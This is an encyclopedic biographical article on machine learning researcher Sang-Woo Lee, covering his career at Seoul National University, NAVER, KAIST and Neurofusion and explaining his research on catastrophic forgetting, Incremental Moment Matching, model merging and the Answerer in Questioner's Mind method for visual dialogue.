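# Sang-Woo Lee: career and research at Seoul National University, NAVER, KAIST and Neurofusion

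## Career and posts, from Seoul National University to Neurofusion

Sang-Woo Lee (이상우) is a South Korean machine learning researcher. He is a research scientist at Neurofusion, a finance startup, according to the alumni list on the Seoul National University (SNU) Biointelligence Lab's *Team* page. He completed his doctorate at that lab in 2018, then spent several years at NAVER, the internet company that runs South Korea's best-known search engine. There he started a project on automated telephone agents and later led research on language models. From October 2021 he was also an adjunct professor at KAIST, a science and technology university in Daejeon.

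Lee first studied the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when they learn new ones. At NAVER, he turned to conversation and large language models.

### Neural networks, parameters, training and language models

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and sends the output to the next layer. A network that sorts photographs takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs a probability for each label.

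The weights are the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output for each input. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the w's and b are parameters and f is the fixed curve. Small networks have thousands of parameters, and large language models have billions or more.

Training sets the network's parameters. A program starts from random values, runs the network on example data and measures the error as a single number, the loss L. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters and η for the step size. It repeats this many thousands of times.

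Each of those steps adjusts the network to fit only the examples in use at that moment. If engineers train a network on birds and then on cars, the second round of training can overwrite the values it used to recognise birds. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it was the subject of Lee's doctorate.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. A program can generate text by picking one of these, adding it to the passage and running the model again.

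### Doctorate under Byoung-Tak Zhang

Lee completed a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2012, with a minor in Brain-Mind-Behavior. This combination suited the lab he joined for his doctorate, SNU's Biointelligence Lab, which studies how biological minds work and tries to build machines that learn in similar ways. Byoung-Tak Zhang, a professor in the School of Computer Science and Engineering, directs the lab, and its alumni hold degrees in neuroscience, cognitive science and bioinformatics as well as computer science. The lab's home page now lists robots first among its interests, particularly robots that keep adapting to a changing environment for as long as they operate. Lee's dissertation dealt with the same kind of continuous adaptation in wearable devices.

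The university awarded Lee his doctorate in August 2018, with Zhang as adviser. In his dissertation, *Lifelong Learning of Everyday Human Behaviors using Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, 2018), he set out to build a program for a wearable device that would recognise its wearer's situation from a stream of sensor data and keep adapting to that person. Such data arrive in order, day after day, and neural networks trained this way forget what they learned earlier. His two remedies, named in the subtitle, were Dual Memory Architecture and Incremental Moment Matching.

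The first remedy borrows from complementary learning systems theory, a proposal in neuroscience that learning over a lifetime takes two cooperating systems. On this theory the hippocampus records individual experiences quickly, and the neocortex extracts general structure from them slowly. Lee's architecture has a counterpart for each:

- The slow part consists of deep networks. When enough new data have accumulated, the system adds a new deep module, and this module starts from the parameters of an existing one instead of from random values, a technique Lee calls weight transfer.
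- The fast part is a shallow model that takes the features computed by the deep modules as its input and updates itself as each new observation comes in. Lee used a "hypernetwork" here, which in the Zhang lab's vocabulary means a model built on combinations of several input features at once. (Elsewhere in machine learning the word usually means a network that generates another network's parameters.)

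The division of labour lets the system respond to new data at once while updating the deep networks, which take a lot of time and computation to train, only occasionally. Lee had published the design two years before the dissertation, as first author with Zhang as last author, in *Dual-Memory Deep Learning Architectures for Lifelong Learning of Everyday Human Behaviors* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2016). They presented it as a way to follow slow-changing global patterns and fast-changing local behaviour together, and named digital assistants and humanoid robots as eventual uses.

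The second remedy, Incremental Moment Matching (IMM), merges the parameters of networks trained on successive tasks. It too had already appeared in a conference paper, *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Incremental Moment Matching* (2017).

A preliminary chapter on sum-product networks precedes both methods. These are probability models made of layers that add and multiply, arranged so that many exact probabilities can be computed efficiently. Lee developed two ways of updating such a model as data arrive, one of which also grows the model's structure. He then discussed how approaches that work in probability models might carry over to deep networks. The chapter helps explain why IMM, the later of the two methods, treats a network's parameters as uncertain quantities with their own probability distribution.

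Lee tested both remedies on artificial benchmarks and on a "lifelog", a record of daily life collected over 46 days through Google Glass, a pair of camera-equipped glasses. He reports that they outperformed the methods he compared them with, though 46 days is a short time over which to judge lifelong learning. He called his attempts "valuable and promising", but wrote that catastrophic forgetting remained unsolved after nearly three decades of research because nobody understood the mechanism of deep learning well enough. The dissertation has no chapter on his other well-documented project of the period, Answerer in Questioner's Mind (AQM), a method for choosing what a program asks.

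### NAVER

Lee joined NAVER in July 2018, a month before the date on his doctorate. According to the Biointelligence Lab's own list, sixteen other alumni have held posts at NAVER or its subsidiaries. They include Donghyun Kwak, a co-author of the dual-memory paper, who became an AI leader at NAVER. The lab also worked for NAVER from December 2014 to November 2015 on recognising objects from single examples and by incremental learning, according to one member's project record in SNU Biointelligence Lab's *Historical Research Participation*. This was close to Lee's own subject, but another member's record cannot show whether he worked on the project.

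The fullest account of Lee's first years at NAVER is his speaker profile on Underline, a website that hosts conference talks. On arriving he founded DUET, an "AI ARS" project, and was its first member. ARS is the usual Korean term for an automatic response system that answers telephone calls. A conventional system plays a recorded menu and waits for the caller to press a key, whereas an AI system has to transcribe the caller's speech, work out what the caller wants and speak a reply before the caller loses patience. NAVER and Line, its affiliated messaging company, later extended DUET into a broader programme for call centres, with products that include AiCall and CareCall, NAVER's automated service for checking on people's health and welfare. The profile is the only source for the claim that he founded DUET, and speakers usually supply such texts themselves.

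Lee went on to hold two leading positions at the same time, one on the product side of the company and one in research:

- He was technical leader of the Conversation team at NAVER CLOVA, the company's AI division. The team built the language-processing models behind chatbots, "callbots" (their telephone equivalent) and large-scale systems for interpreting text.
- He was leader of the Language Research team, the natural language processing group of NAVER AI Lab.

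Lee worked on HyperCLOVA, NAVER's largest AI project. According to *HyperCLOVA X*, an article on the European Commission's Futurium website, NAVER had invested heavily in very large models since the autumn of 2020 and made HyperCLOVA, its Korean-centred language model, public in 2021. He also took part in research on the safety of Korean language models with Hwaran Lee, a NAVER colleague with the same surname.

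Underline lists ten talks with Lee's profile, some of them repeats of the same paper. Nine list someone else first, and the exception is the paper that introduced HyperCLOVA. This pattern fits the role of a team leader. It also makes a long publication list from these years weak evidence of what Lee did himself, so each paper has to be examined separately.

He later became a program leader and then an executive director at NAVER Cloud, the group's cloud computing company. His biography on Underline mentions neither title, so it was probably written before he held either.

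### Jung-Woo Ha

Jung-Woo Ha is the colleague who best connects Lee's university years with his NAVER years. Born in Busan in 1977, Ha earned all his degrees in computer science at SNU, including a doctorate from Zhang's lab in 2015, three years before Lee's. He joined NAVER Labs as a staff research scientist that same year, then led Clova AI Research and headed NAVER AI Lab, according to *Jung-Woo Ha*, a speaker biography from the semiconductor trade fair SEMICON Korea. Lee's Language Research team was part of NAVER AI Lab.

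Ha and Lee had worked together before Lee joined NAVER. They co-authored the 2017 paper on IMM, which appeared when Ha was already at NAVER and Lee was still a doctoral student.

Ha oversaw the development of HyperCLOVA X, the successor to HyperCLOVA, and became the best-known Korean advocate of "sovereign AI", the view that a country should have its own AI models as a matter of national strategy, even if foreign ones are good. He entered politics in June 2025, when President Lee Jae Myung made him senior presidential secretary for AI future planning, a new role. Asia Business Daily's *"AI Twin Engines" Ha Jungwoo and Bae Kyunghoon* described it as one of the two central posts in the government's AI policy. The article also reported concerns that a heavy emphasis on sovereign AI might lead the government to neglect other areas. Sang-Woo Lee shared a laboratory and an employer with Ha, but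 that is no reason to attribute Ha's positions or disputes to him.

### KAIST, and two researchers with similar names

Lee became an adjunct professor at KAIST's Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI in October 2021, according to Underline's biography of him. Adjunct professors teach or supervise part-time, and Lee's main job was at NAVER. It is unclear whether the KAIST appointment has ended, because the biography describes it in the present tense but does the same for his NAVER jobs, which are over.

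Sang-Woo Lee is easily confused with Sang Wan Lee, who is also an adjunct professor at KAIST's Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI. Sang Wan Lee's main post is in KAIST's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences, where he holds an endowed chair, and he is the founding director of the university's Center for Neuroscience-inspired Artificial Intelligence. Because Sang-Woo Lee studied Brain-Mind-Behavior and modelled a memory system on the hippocampus, their research topics do not reliably distinguish them, and the spelling of the given name is a safer guide. Sang Won Lee of Virginia Tech is a third researcher, with no connection to either career.

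### Neurofusion

The date Lee left NAVER is unknown. SNU's alumni list gives his present employer without a year and omits NAVER, although it shows a sequence of jobs for many other alumni. The current version of the list dates from June 2025 or later, since it includes Ha's presidential post. Lee had left NAVER by the time that version was made, but he could have left months or years earlier.

Public information about Neurofusion (which the lab spells NeuroFusion) is more about its founder and chief executive, Hans Choi, than its business. Choi started out on the trading floor of the Chicago Board Options Exchange and worked at hedge funds in Boston and Hong Kong. He then became a data scientist at Kensho, a company that applied AI to finance. After the financial information company S&P Global bought Kensho, Choi was a lead data scientist in S&P Global's corporate division, then left to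 found Neurofusion. This account comes from the speaker list for S&P Global Market Intelligence's *8th Korea Quantitative Investment Conference*.

The programme lists Neurofusion as a "fintech startup" without describing a product or mentioning Lee. Only the shared name and field link Choi's company to Lee's employer. The conference sessions covered AI investment analysts built on language models and the use of ChatGPT to construct portfolios. Such work would clearly suit someone with Lee's background, but the agenda is not evidence of what Choi's company sells.

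Seungjae Jung, another member of Zhang's lab, also went to Neurofusion, as a research engineer. Jung took a master's degree in the lab in 2020 and, before joining Neurofusion, worked as a machine learning technical leader at NAVER and as a researcher at Kakao, NAVER's main domestic rival. It cannot be established what either Lee or Jung works on at Neurofusion, or whether Lee still does research intended for publication.

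## Incremental Moment Matching: learning new tasks without losing old ones

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. Engineers can avoid it by keeping all the old data and retraining on old and new data together, but this takes more computation with each task, and the old data are not always available. Researchers in continual learning aim to prevent forgetting while training one network on a sequence of tasks without keeping all the earlier data.

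### The dual-memory system and the Lifelog data

*Dual Memory Architectures for Fast Deep Learning of Stream Data* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2015) described an early version of the dual-memory system, which added a deep network for each block of, for example, 10,000 examples. Its shallow model multiplied pairs of features from the deep networks and fitted a linear regression to the products. Linear regression can be updated exactly, so adding one example gives the same weights as refitting on all the examples so far. This part of the system therefore loses nothing it learned from earlier examples, as long as the deep networks' features stay fixed.

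The weakness was that memory use and running time grew with the amount of data. Lee and colleagues found that they could keep three of ten networks and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy, but only when the distribution of the data stayed the same, and in data from daily life it changes.

The later versions of the system were tested on that kind of data. The Lifelog dataset contains 660,000 instances of first-person video, one per second, from three people who wore Google Glass over 46 days. That is about 183 hours, or four hours a day. Each instance has labels for location, sub-location and activity, and new classes keep appearing as the days pass. *Dual-memory neural networks for modeling cognitive activities of humans via wearable sensors* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) also reports tests on a stream of images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The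 system again outperformed other online learning methods there.

### How IMM merges networks

Incremental Moment Matching (IMM) produces a single network however many tasks there are. Lee developed it with four co-authors, including Ha and Zhang, and NAVER helped to fund the work. For two tasks, the procedure in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Incremental Moment Matching* has three steps:

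1. Train a network on the first task and save its parameters, μ₁.
2. Copy μ₁ into a second network and train that network on the second task's data alone, which gives μ₂.
3. Merge μ₁ and μ₂, parameter by parameter, into one network.

Training on a third task starts from μ₂. Lee's team also tried starting from the merged network, but this made the results worse in their test.

The name comes from the statistics behind the third step. The team treated each trained parameter as having a posterior, a probability distribution over its possible values given the evidence, rather than one fixed value. They assumed that each posterior was Gaussian (bell-shaped), so two "moments" describe it: its mean, which is the trained value, and its variance. Merging then means finding one Gaussian to represent several.

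Mean-IMM takes a weighted average of the trained values, μ = α₁μ₁ + α₂μ₂, where the mixing weights α sum to 1. This average is the mean of the Gaussian with the smallest average divergence from the separate Gaussians.

Mode-IMM also takes account of how precisely each task fixes the parameter:

μ = (α₁F₁μ₁ + α₂F₂μ₂) / (α₁F₁ + α₂F₂)

Here F is the Fisher information. To estimate it, a program measures how steeply the log of the network's predicted probabilities changes as the parameter changes, squares that slope and averages the result over the training examples. A high value means that even a small change in the parameter would alter the predictions, so only a narrow range of values fits the data. Lee's team used F as an estimate of precision, the inverse of the variance. The formula gives the exact peak (mode) of the product of the two Gaussians, but only an approximate peak of their mixture.

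For example, suppose the two tasks have equal weights and a parameter has an old value of 0 with precision 9 and a new value of 1 with precision 1. Mean-IMM averages the values without using the precisions, which gives 0.5. Mode-IMM gives (9 × 0 + 1 × 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.1, which is closer to the old value because the old task depends much more heavily on this parameter.

### Why the networks need a common starting point

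Averaging the parameters of two independently trained networks usually produces a network that performs much worse than either. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, does not change a network's output, so two networks with different random starting values can solve the same task with their units in different orders. Suppose that in one network unit 1 responds to loops and unit 2 to straight strokes, while in the other it is the reverse. Averaging produces two units that respond weakly to both. The two solutions are separate minima of the loss, and their average lies in a region of higher loss between them.

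Weight-transfer, the copying in step 2, starts the second network with the first network's parameters. Lee's team reported that IMM "does not work at all" without it. To show why, they trained a network in turn on three random sets of 6,000 CIFAR-10 images, each time starting from the previous parameters. The average of the three solutions performed better than any one of them. When they trained the second network from scratch, a high loss barrier separated it from the first. This was an easier case than merging networks for different tasks, because all three sets came from the same collection.

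Two further techniques smooth the path between the old and new solutions:

- L2-transfer adds a penalty to the loss, λ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖², which grows with the distance from the old parameters. Other methods use a large λ to hold the network in place. Lee's team used a small one, because they wanted a smooth path more than a short one.
- Drop-transfer, which the team invented, adapts dropout, a common technique that switches off a random share of units at each training step. In drop-transfer, a unit that is switched off goes back to its old weights instead of to zero. The program adjusts the other units' weights so that the average over many steps still equals the new value.

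### Results on digits, birds and daily life

The main competing method was elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017. EWC also uses Fisher information, but applies it during training by adding a penalty of (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)² to the loss, which discourages changes to parameters important to the old task. IMM lets those parameters change freely and combines the two solutions after training.

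The first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In "disjoint MNIST", a network learns the digits 0 to 4, then 5 to 9, and finally has to choose among all ten. Lee's team ran each method with its most natural settings ("untuned") and again with settings adjusted by hand.

| Method | Untuned | Hand-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 47.72% | 71.32% |
| EWC | 47.84% | 52.72% |
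| L2-transfer without merging | not given | 85.81% |
| Mean-IMM | 90.45% | 91.92% |
| Mode-IMM | 91.49% | 92.02% |
| Mean-IMM with L2- and drop-transfer | 66.10% | 93.97% |
| Mode-IMM with L2- and drop-transfer | 93.97% | 94.12% |

A score near 50% generally means that the network can recognise one half of the digits but not the other. No example in the second round of training is labelled 0 to 4, so training pushes the biases of those five outputs (the constants added to their scores) far below zero, and the network stops predicting those digits. Merging averages these biases with those from the first round, which probably accounts for much of IMM's lead.

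That lead was only about 0.1 percentage points on "shuffled MNIST", where all three tasks use the same ten labels. The first task is ordinary MNIST, and each of the others rearranges the pixels of every image in one fixed, random order. The best version of IMM, mode-IMM with L2-transfer, scored 98.30%, against about 98.2% for EWC, a figure taken from Kirkpatrick's paper. Mean-IMM without the extra techniques reached 95.02% after tuning, slightly below the roughly 95.5% that Kirkpatrick's team had reported for plain training with dropout. Lee's team wrote that EWC suits this test because many pixels in MNIST are always blank. The weights attached to them have zero Fisher information, so EWC can change them freely for the next task.

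The third test moved from ImageNet, with about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, to about 5,000 photographs of 200 kinds of bird. The previous best method was learning without forgetting, which uses the old network's outputs for the new images as extra training targets. Lee's team merged a network trained this way with one in which only the last layer was trained on the birds. With a mixing weight of 0.8 for the new task, mean-IMM scored 59.08% on birds, just over one point above the previous best, and 55.08% on ImageNet, almost exactly the same as before. An equal mix scored about a point higher on ImageNet and about a point lower on birds.

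On the Lifelog data, the most realistic of the four tests, IMM roughly matched the dual-memory system. Its main advantage was that it needed fewer computing resources, because it used one network instead of several. Mode-IMM was better at recognising sub-locations (75.76% against 72.36%) and activities (54.07% against 52.92%), and slightly worse at locations (77.14% against 78.11%). Ordinary fine-tuning scored 64.13% on sub-locations, 50.00% on activities and 68.27% on locations.

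### Tuning, correlations and unlike tasks

Lee's team chose the tuned values by hand, without separate validation data, partly to find the best score each method could reach. Because those scores are upper limits, the untuned results are a fairer guide to ordinary use, and mode-IMM does well on them. But with tuning, L2-transfer alone reached 85.81% on disjoint MNIST, so merging adds six to eight points, much less than the advantage of about 43 points that the untuned comparison with EWC suggests.

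The EWC result was also too low. Ritter, Botev and Barber repeated the disjoint test in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018), using a wide range of penalty strengths and lower learning rates for the second task. EWC did significantly better than Lee's team had reported but still did not match IMM.

Lee and his co-authors attributed EWC's failure to its assumption that parameters are uncorrelated, which mode-IMM also makes. This assumption reduces the number of variances and covariances to store from D² to D for a network with D parameters, but they called it "too naïve in general". They argued that the output biases matter most in disjoint MNIST but are not guaranteed to have the highest Fisher information. They suggested a matrix Gaussian distribution, which can represent correlations between weights.

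The following year, Ritter and colleagues proposed a method that uses such a distribution. It approximates the curvature of the loss in each layer as a product of two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the loss's sensitivity to the layer's outputs. This captures correlations within a layer but not between layers. Over a sequence of 50 shuffled versions of MNIST, the method kept average accuracy above 90%, far better than methods that ignored correlations. On disjoint MNIST, though, it did only slightly better than EWC, which suggests that correlations explain little of EWC's trouble there.

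Mode-IMM has a separate problem with tasks of different kinds. In the bird experiment, it needed a mixing weight of 0.99 for the new task to get a result comparable to mean-IMM's at 0.8. Lee's team attributed this to the very different sizes of the two datasets, which put their Fisher values on different scales. Equal mixing weights then don't give the two tasks equal influence. The first network also had no outputs for birds, so the team had to merge the output layer by a separate rule.

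Mean-IMM becomes unbalanced for another reason. The theory assumes that each network reflects only its own task, but the transfer techniques carry old knowledge into the new network. An equal average then gives the old task too much weight, which is why untuned mean-IMM fell to 66.10% with both extra techniques. Users can correct the balance at any time without retraining if they have kept each task's parameters. EWC doesn't allow this because it fixes the balance during training.

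### From IMM to model merging

Model merging became a busy field in the 2020s, when developers began to publish many fine-tuned versions of the same large pre-trained models. These versions share a starting point, which IMM depends on. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, combined them using the same formula as mode-IMM for uncorrelated parameters. Merging two language models this way took about a sixth of the computation of fine-tuning. The overview *Model Merging* (2026) presents Fisher-weighted merging as a canonical method.

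Matena and Raffel discuss EWC but do not cite IMM, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence. Marouf, Roy and colleagues do not cite IMM either in *Weighted Ensemble Models Are Strong Continual Learners* (2023). They averaged old and new weights after each task, with and without Fisher information, and called their method the first to use weight averaging against forgetting in class-incremental learning, where a network has to choose among all the classes it has seen without being told which task an image comes from. Lee's team had averaged weights six years earlier for disjoint MNIST, which is a test of that kind. *Revitalizing the Beginning* (2026) credits MagMax, a method from 2024, with extending merging to continual learning. Ritter's team did cite IMM and used its result as a target.

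These later experiments do support Lee's main practical finding. Marouf and colleagues divided a dataset of 196 car models into ten tasks and averaged the resulting networks equally. Final accuracy was 36.20% when every task started from the original pre-trained model, and 71.82% when each started from the latest average. Fisher weighting, with more weight on recent tasks, raised it to 76.96%, close to the 80.31% from training on all the data at once. IMM instead starts each task from the previous task's unmerged network, which Lee's team had found worked better.

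*Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2025) shows most clearly what averaging loses. Hess and colleagues added small coloured or noisy patches to photographs so that each patch revealed the correct label, then merged networks that had learned different patches. Knowledge that both networks shared survived or improved, but the ability to use either patch faded quickly. Networks trained one after the other merged better than networks trained separately, which again favours weight-transfer, but they also lost task-specific knowledge. They concluded that simple merging suits similar tasks, or cases where general ability matters most.

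Researchers still use the basic recipe. *Merge then Realign* (2025) applies it to language models that also handle other kinds of input, such as images. Each stage of training starts from the previous weights and ends with a running average. Much of the newest work sets a harder problem, in which finished models arrive one at a time. *Robust and Efficient Continual Model Merging via Global Singular Subspace Separation* (2026) defines this problem so that the merging program can use only the newest model and the previous merged one, not earlier models or their data. The program also has no control over training, so it cannot use L2-transfer or drop-transfer.

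*Unlocking the Potential of Continual Model Merging* (2026) divides recent methods for this problem into two families. One keeps adding up the changes that fine-tuning made to a common base model, while the other first removes the parts of each change that would interfere with earlier ones. Simple averages now serve as baselines. *When the Merge Coefficient Stops Mattering* (2026) includes both plain and Fisher-weighted averages in its comparisons on image collections divided into as many as 20 tasks.

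## Answerer in Questioner's Mind: choosing what to ask

Lee's other main doctoral project was Answerer in Questioner's Mind (AQM), which Lee developed with Yu-Jung Heo and Zhang. In AQM, a program predicts how its partner would reply in every possible case, then asks the question whose answer should reveal the most.

### GuessWhat?!

The main test was GuessWhat?!, a game for two players who look at the same photograph. The answerer knows which object in it is the target. The questioner asks yes-or-no questions and then picks one object from a list. The answerer can also reply "not applicable". De Vries, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *GuessWhat?!*, published about 150,000 games between people, with 800,000 questions and answers on 66,000 images, or just over five questions per game. A photograph has fewer than ten candidate objects on average, and a random guess is right 16% of the time.

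Earlier programs used a neural network to write the questions word by word. Under supervised learning, the network imitates questions that people asked. Under reinforcement learning, it plays many games with an answerer program and is rewarded when the final guess is right. The network learns a strategy indirectly in both cases, whereas AQM calculates one.

### How AQM chooses a question

Lee, Heo and Zhang (2018), in *Answerer in Questioner's Mind*, gave the questioner its own neural network that imitates the answerer. Each turn has four steps:

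1. For every candidate object and every question on a fixed list, the network estimates the probability of each reply.
2. The program computes the information gain of each question, the expected fall in uncertainty about the target once someone answers it.
3. It asks the question with the highest gain.
4. It multiplies each object's probability by the chance of the actual reply if that object were the target, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives the posterior, which becomes the starting point for the next turn.

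The questions on the list come from the training data, so AQM writes none of its own. The information gain of a question q is

I(q) = Σ_c Σ_a p(c) p(a | c, q) log₂ [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

Here c runs over the objects and a over the possible replies. p(c) is the current probability that object c is the target, p(a | c, q) is the predicted probability of reply a to question q if it is, and p(a | q) is the average of p(a | c, q) over all objects, weighted by p(c). A question scores well if the likely reply differs from object to object and can be predicted confidently given the target. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits.

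Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a cat, a car and a bus, all equally likely to be the target. The uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. "Is it an animal?" splits the objects two and two, so a truthful answer leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, a gain of 1 bit. "Is it the dog?" splits them one and three. A "yes" identifies the target, but three times out of four the answer is "no" and three objects remain. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × log₂ 3 = 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits.

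If the answerer is wrong 10% of the time, "Is it an animal?" yields only 0.53 bits of information. After a "yes", the dog and the cat each have a probability of 0.45, and the car and the bus each have 0.05. The vehicles are still possible, so later answers can raise their probabilities again.

The example also shows a weakness in AQM, which predicts each reply from only the object and the question and ignores the earlier conversation. If the questioner asked "Is it an animal?" a second time, the formula would give an information gain of another 0.21 bits, although an answerer that always gives the same reply to the same question would add no information.

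### Accuracy, and what the questioner knew about its partner

| Questioner | Questions asked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 5 | 46.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | about 4.1 | 52.3% |
| AQM | 5 | 72.89% |
| AQM | 10 | 78.72% |
| People | varies | 84.4% |

When Lee's team kept AQM's method of guessing but picked the questions at random, accuracy was 46.36%, about the same as supervised learning. Most of AQM's lead therefore comes from its choice of questions. A new reinforcement learning system soon reached 60.8% after five questions, which narrowed AQM's lead over reinforcement learning from about 20 points to 12.

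These comparisons may still overstate AQM's performance, because the answerer was also a neural network. A standard answerer for this game is right only 78.5% of the time. If its errors were random, a question that split the objects evenly would yield only about a quarter of a bit of information. But a network's errors follow patterns. For instance, it might regularly answer "no" when asked whether a van is a car. A questioner that has learned from this answerer's replies can predict such mistakes and extract information even from wrong answers. Training both networks on the same human games has a similar effect, because they may learn the same mistakes. Neither advantage would carry over to an unfamiliar answerer.

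Lee, Heo and Zhang addressed this by splitting the training data in half. The answerer learned from one half, and the questioner's model of the answerer learned from the other. In the stricter version, that model learned only from people's replies. In the other version, it learned from the answerer's replies to the questions in its half, so the two networks shared no training data but the model still reflected how that particular answerer tended to reply. Even the stricter version is easier than questioning a new group of people, since both halves come from the same collection of games.

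### AQM+: ten thousand images and answers in sentences

Lee extended the method after moving to NAVER, with Ha among his co-authors. *Large-Scale Answerer in Questioner's Mind for Visual Dialog Question Generation* (Lee, Gao and colleagues, 2019) applies the new version, AQM+, to a harder game called GuessWhich. The questioner sees a one-sentence caption and has to identify the matching picture among 9,628. The answerer can reply with any sentence, so the information gain formula has to sum over an unlimited number of answers. Even with only 100 possible answers, the original method would need about 20 million calculations to compare 20 questions.

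At every turn, AQM+ selects the 20 most probable images and the 20 most probable questions from a network that writes questions based on the conversation so far. For each question, it predicts one answer per image, which gives 20 answers per question and 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 calculations in total. Doubling the number of images, questions and answers multiplies the calculations by eight, but in one test it raised the score only from 94.64 to 94.79. AQM+ also takes earlier questions and answers into account when it predicts a reply, which removes the weakness with repeated questions.

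The score is the average percentile of the correct image in the questioner's ranking. With the caption alone, the score was 95.45, an "error" of 4.55 points. The table shows scores after ten questions.

| Questioner | Percentile | Cut in error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 95.72 | 5.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, both players | 95.69 | 5.3% |
| AQM+, model trained on human dialogues | 97.17 | 38% |
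| AQM+, model trained on the answerer's replies | 98.25 | 61.5% |
| AQM+, with the answerer itself as the model | 99.22 | 83% |

The 61.5% reduction that Lee and colleagues present as their main result comes from a questioner trained on its partner's replies. The 38% reduction is fairer to compare with supervised learning's, and is still more than six times as large. At a percentile of 98.25, about 170 of the 9,628 images still rank above the correct one on average, so neither figure means that AQM+ usually found the picture.

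Better questions explain less of the gain here than in GuessWhat?!. When the team combined the supervised network's questions with AQM+'s way of updating probabilities, the score was 96.37, more than half of the way from 95.45 to 97.17. Combining AQM+'s questions with the supervised network's guesser brought no improvement, since a well-chosen question doesn't help a guesser that can't use the answer.

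The answers were also poor. A model of the same type as the answerer picked the right reply from 100 options 41.2% of the time from the question alone, and only 45.5% of the time when it also had the image and the conversation. Most of its replies therefore reflected how people usually answer such a question, which does little to distinguish one picture from another.

The main drawback of AQM+ was its speed. It took about three seconds to produce a question, compared with a tenth of a second for supervised learning. Three seconds would be a long silence in a phone call, and Lee was building telephone products at NAVER.

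### Does self-play prepare a program to talk with people?

Lee used AQM to argue more broadly that self-play, in which two programs converse without a person, prepares an agent for people only to the extent that its partner is a good model of a person. Self-play rewards whatever succeeds with the current partner. If both programs change during training, they can drift into a private code in which words lose their usual meanings. Developers can add a term to the reward that keeps the sentences fluent, but a fluent answer can still differ from the one a person would give. If only the questioner changes, it adapts to the habits of a fixed program.

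Lee had helped to build an extreme example a year before AQM. *Criteria for Human-Compatible AI in Two-Player Vision-Language Tasks* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2017), a workshop paper to which Lee and Cheolho Han contributed equally, describes two programs that play GuessWhat?! by location alone. The questioner divides the photograph into three vertical strips, and the answerer's three possible replies stand for left, right and middle. The next question divides the chosen strip into three with horizontal lines, and so on. This pair was right 85.85% of the time after four questions and 94.34% after five, better than people and far better than AQM, without recognising any objects. The method works because both programs follow the same rules, and it would fail with a person who used "not applicable" in its ordinary sense.

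The workshop paper therefore proposed a further requirement besides accuracy. A questioner Q is compatible with people if

accuracy(Q with people) > (1 − t) × the best accuracy any questioner achieves with people

where t is a small tolerance. The same condition applies to answerers. Checking it takes human players, which is expensive, so Han and colleagues suggested a substitute: train a network to tell human players from programs, and prefer programs that it mistakes for people. This assumes that a questioner who resembles a person will also work well with one. They did not test that assumption on human players.

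The best direct evidence comes from another group's study, *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), in which people played 560 games of GuessWhich with a program as the answerer. Half of the games used an answerer trained by supervised learning, and half used one with additional training by self-play. After nine questions, people needed an average of 6.86 guesses to find the picture with the supervised answerer and 7.19 with the self-play one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). When programs asked the questions instead, the pair trained by self-play needed 4.7 guesses and the supervised pair 5.6.

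Lee's AQM paper cites this experiment as showing that performance with people "deteriorated" after self-play. That overstates the result, which was that an improvement between programs failed to carry over to people. The experiment also reversed AQM's roles, since people asked the questions and the program answered. Between programs, nearly all of the improvement came from the questioner, so people had little to gain from the new answerer. A stronger test would pair a self-play questioner with human answerers, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues left for future work.

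Lee's own methods have not passed such a test either. Every experiment in the AQM and AQM+ papers pairs one program with another. This may matter because the AQM+ percentile fell from 99.22 to 98.25 to 97.17 as the questioner's model of its partner became less exact, and a person would probably differ from that model more than the test program did. Lee and colleagues suggested updating the model during use, or giving the answers less weight when a user replies in unexpected ways. People also make mistakes. Oshima (2023), in *Pointing out Human Answer Mistakes in a Goal Oriented Visual Dialogue*, studied the wrong answers that people give in GuessWhat?! and found that features such as the type of question help a program detect them. AQM could in principle learn such patterns, because its formula allows a different error rate for every question and object.

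Researchers still rely on self-play, but some now measure more than success. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) scored 150 self-play sessions between models that handle both images and text. One of their four measures was human-likeness, the kind of additional criterion Han and Lee had asked for eight years earlier.

### Information gain after AQM

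Reinforcement learning can also be combined with information gain. In *What Should I Ask?* (2019), Shukla, Elmadjian and colleagues trained a network to write its own GuessWhat?! questions and rewarded it for questions that changed the guesser's probabilities. They added a bonus for concentrating probability on a few objects and gave no credit for repeated questions. With up to eight questions per game, their best version scored 65.79% on new images and 67.19% on new objects in familiar images. Repeated questions fell to 0.36 per game, from 0.82 in an earlier system.

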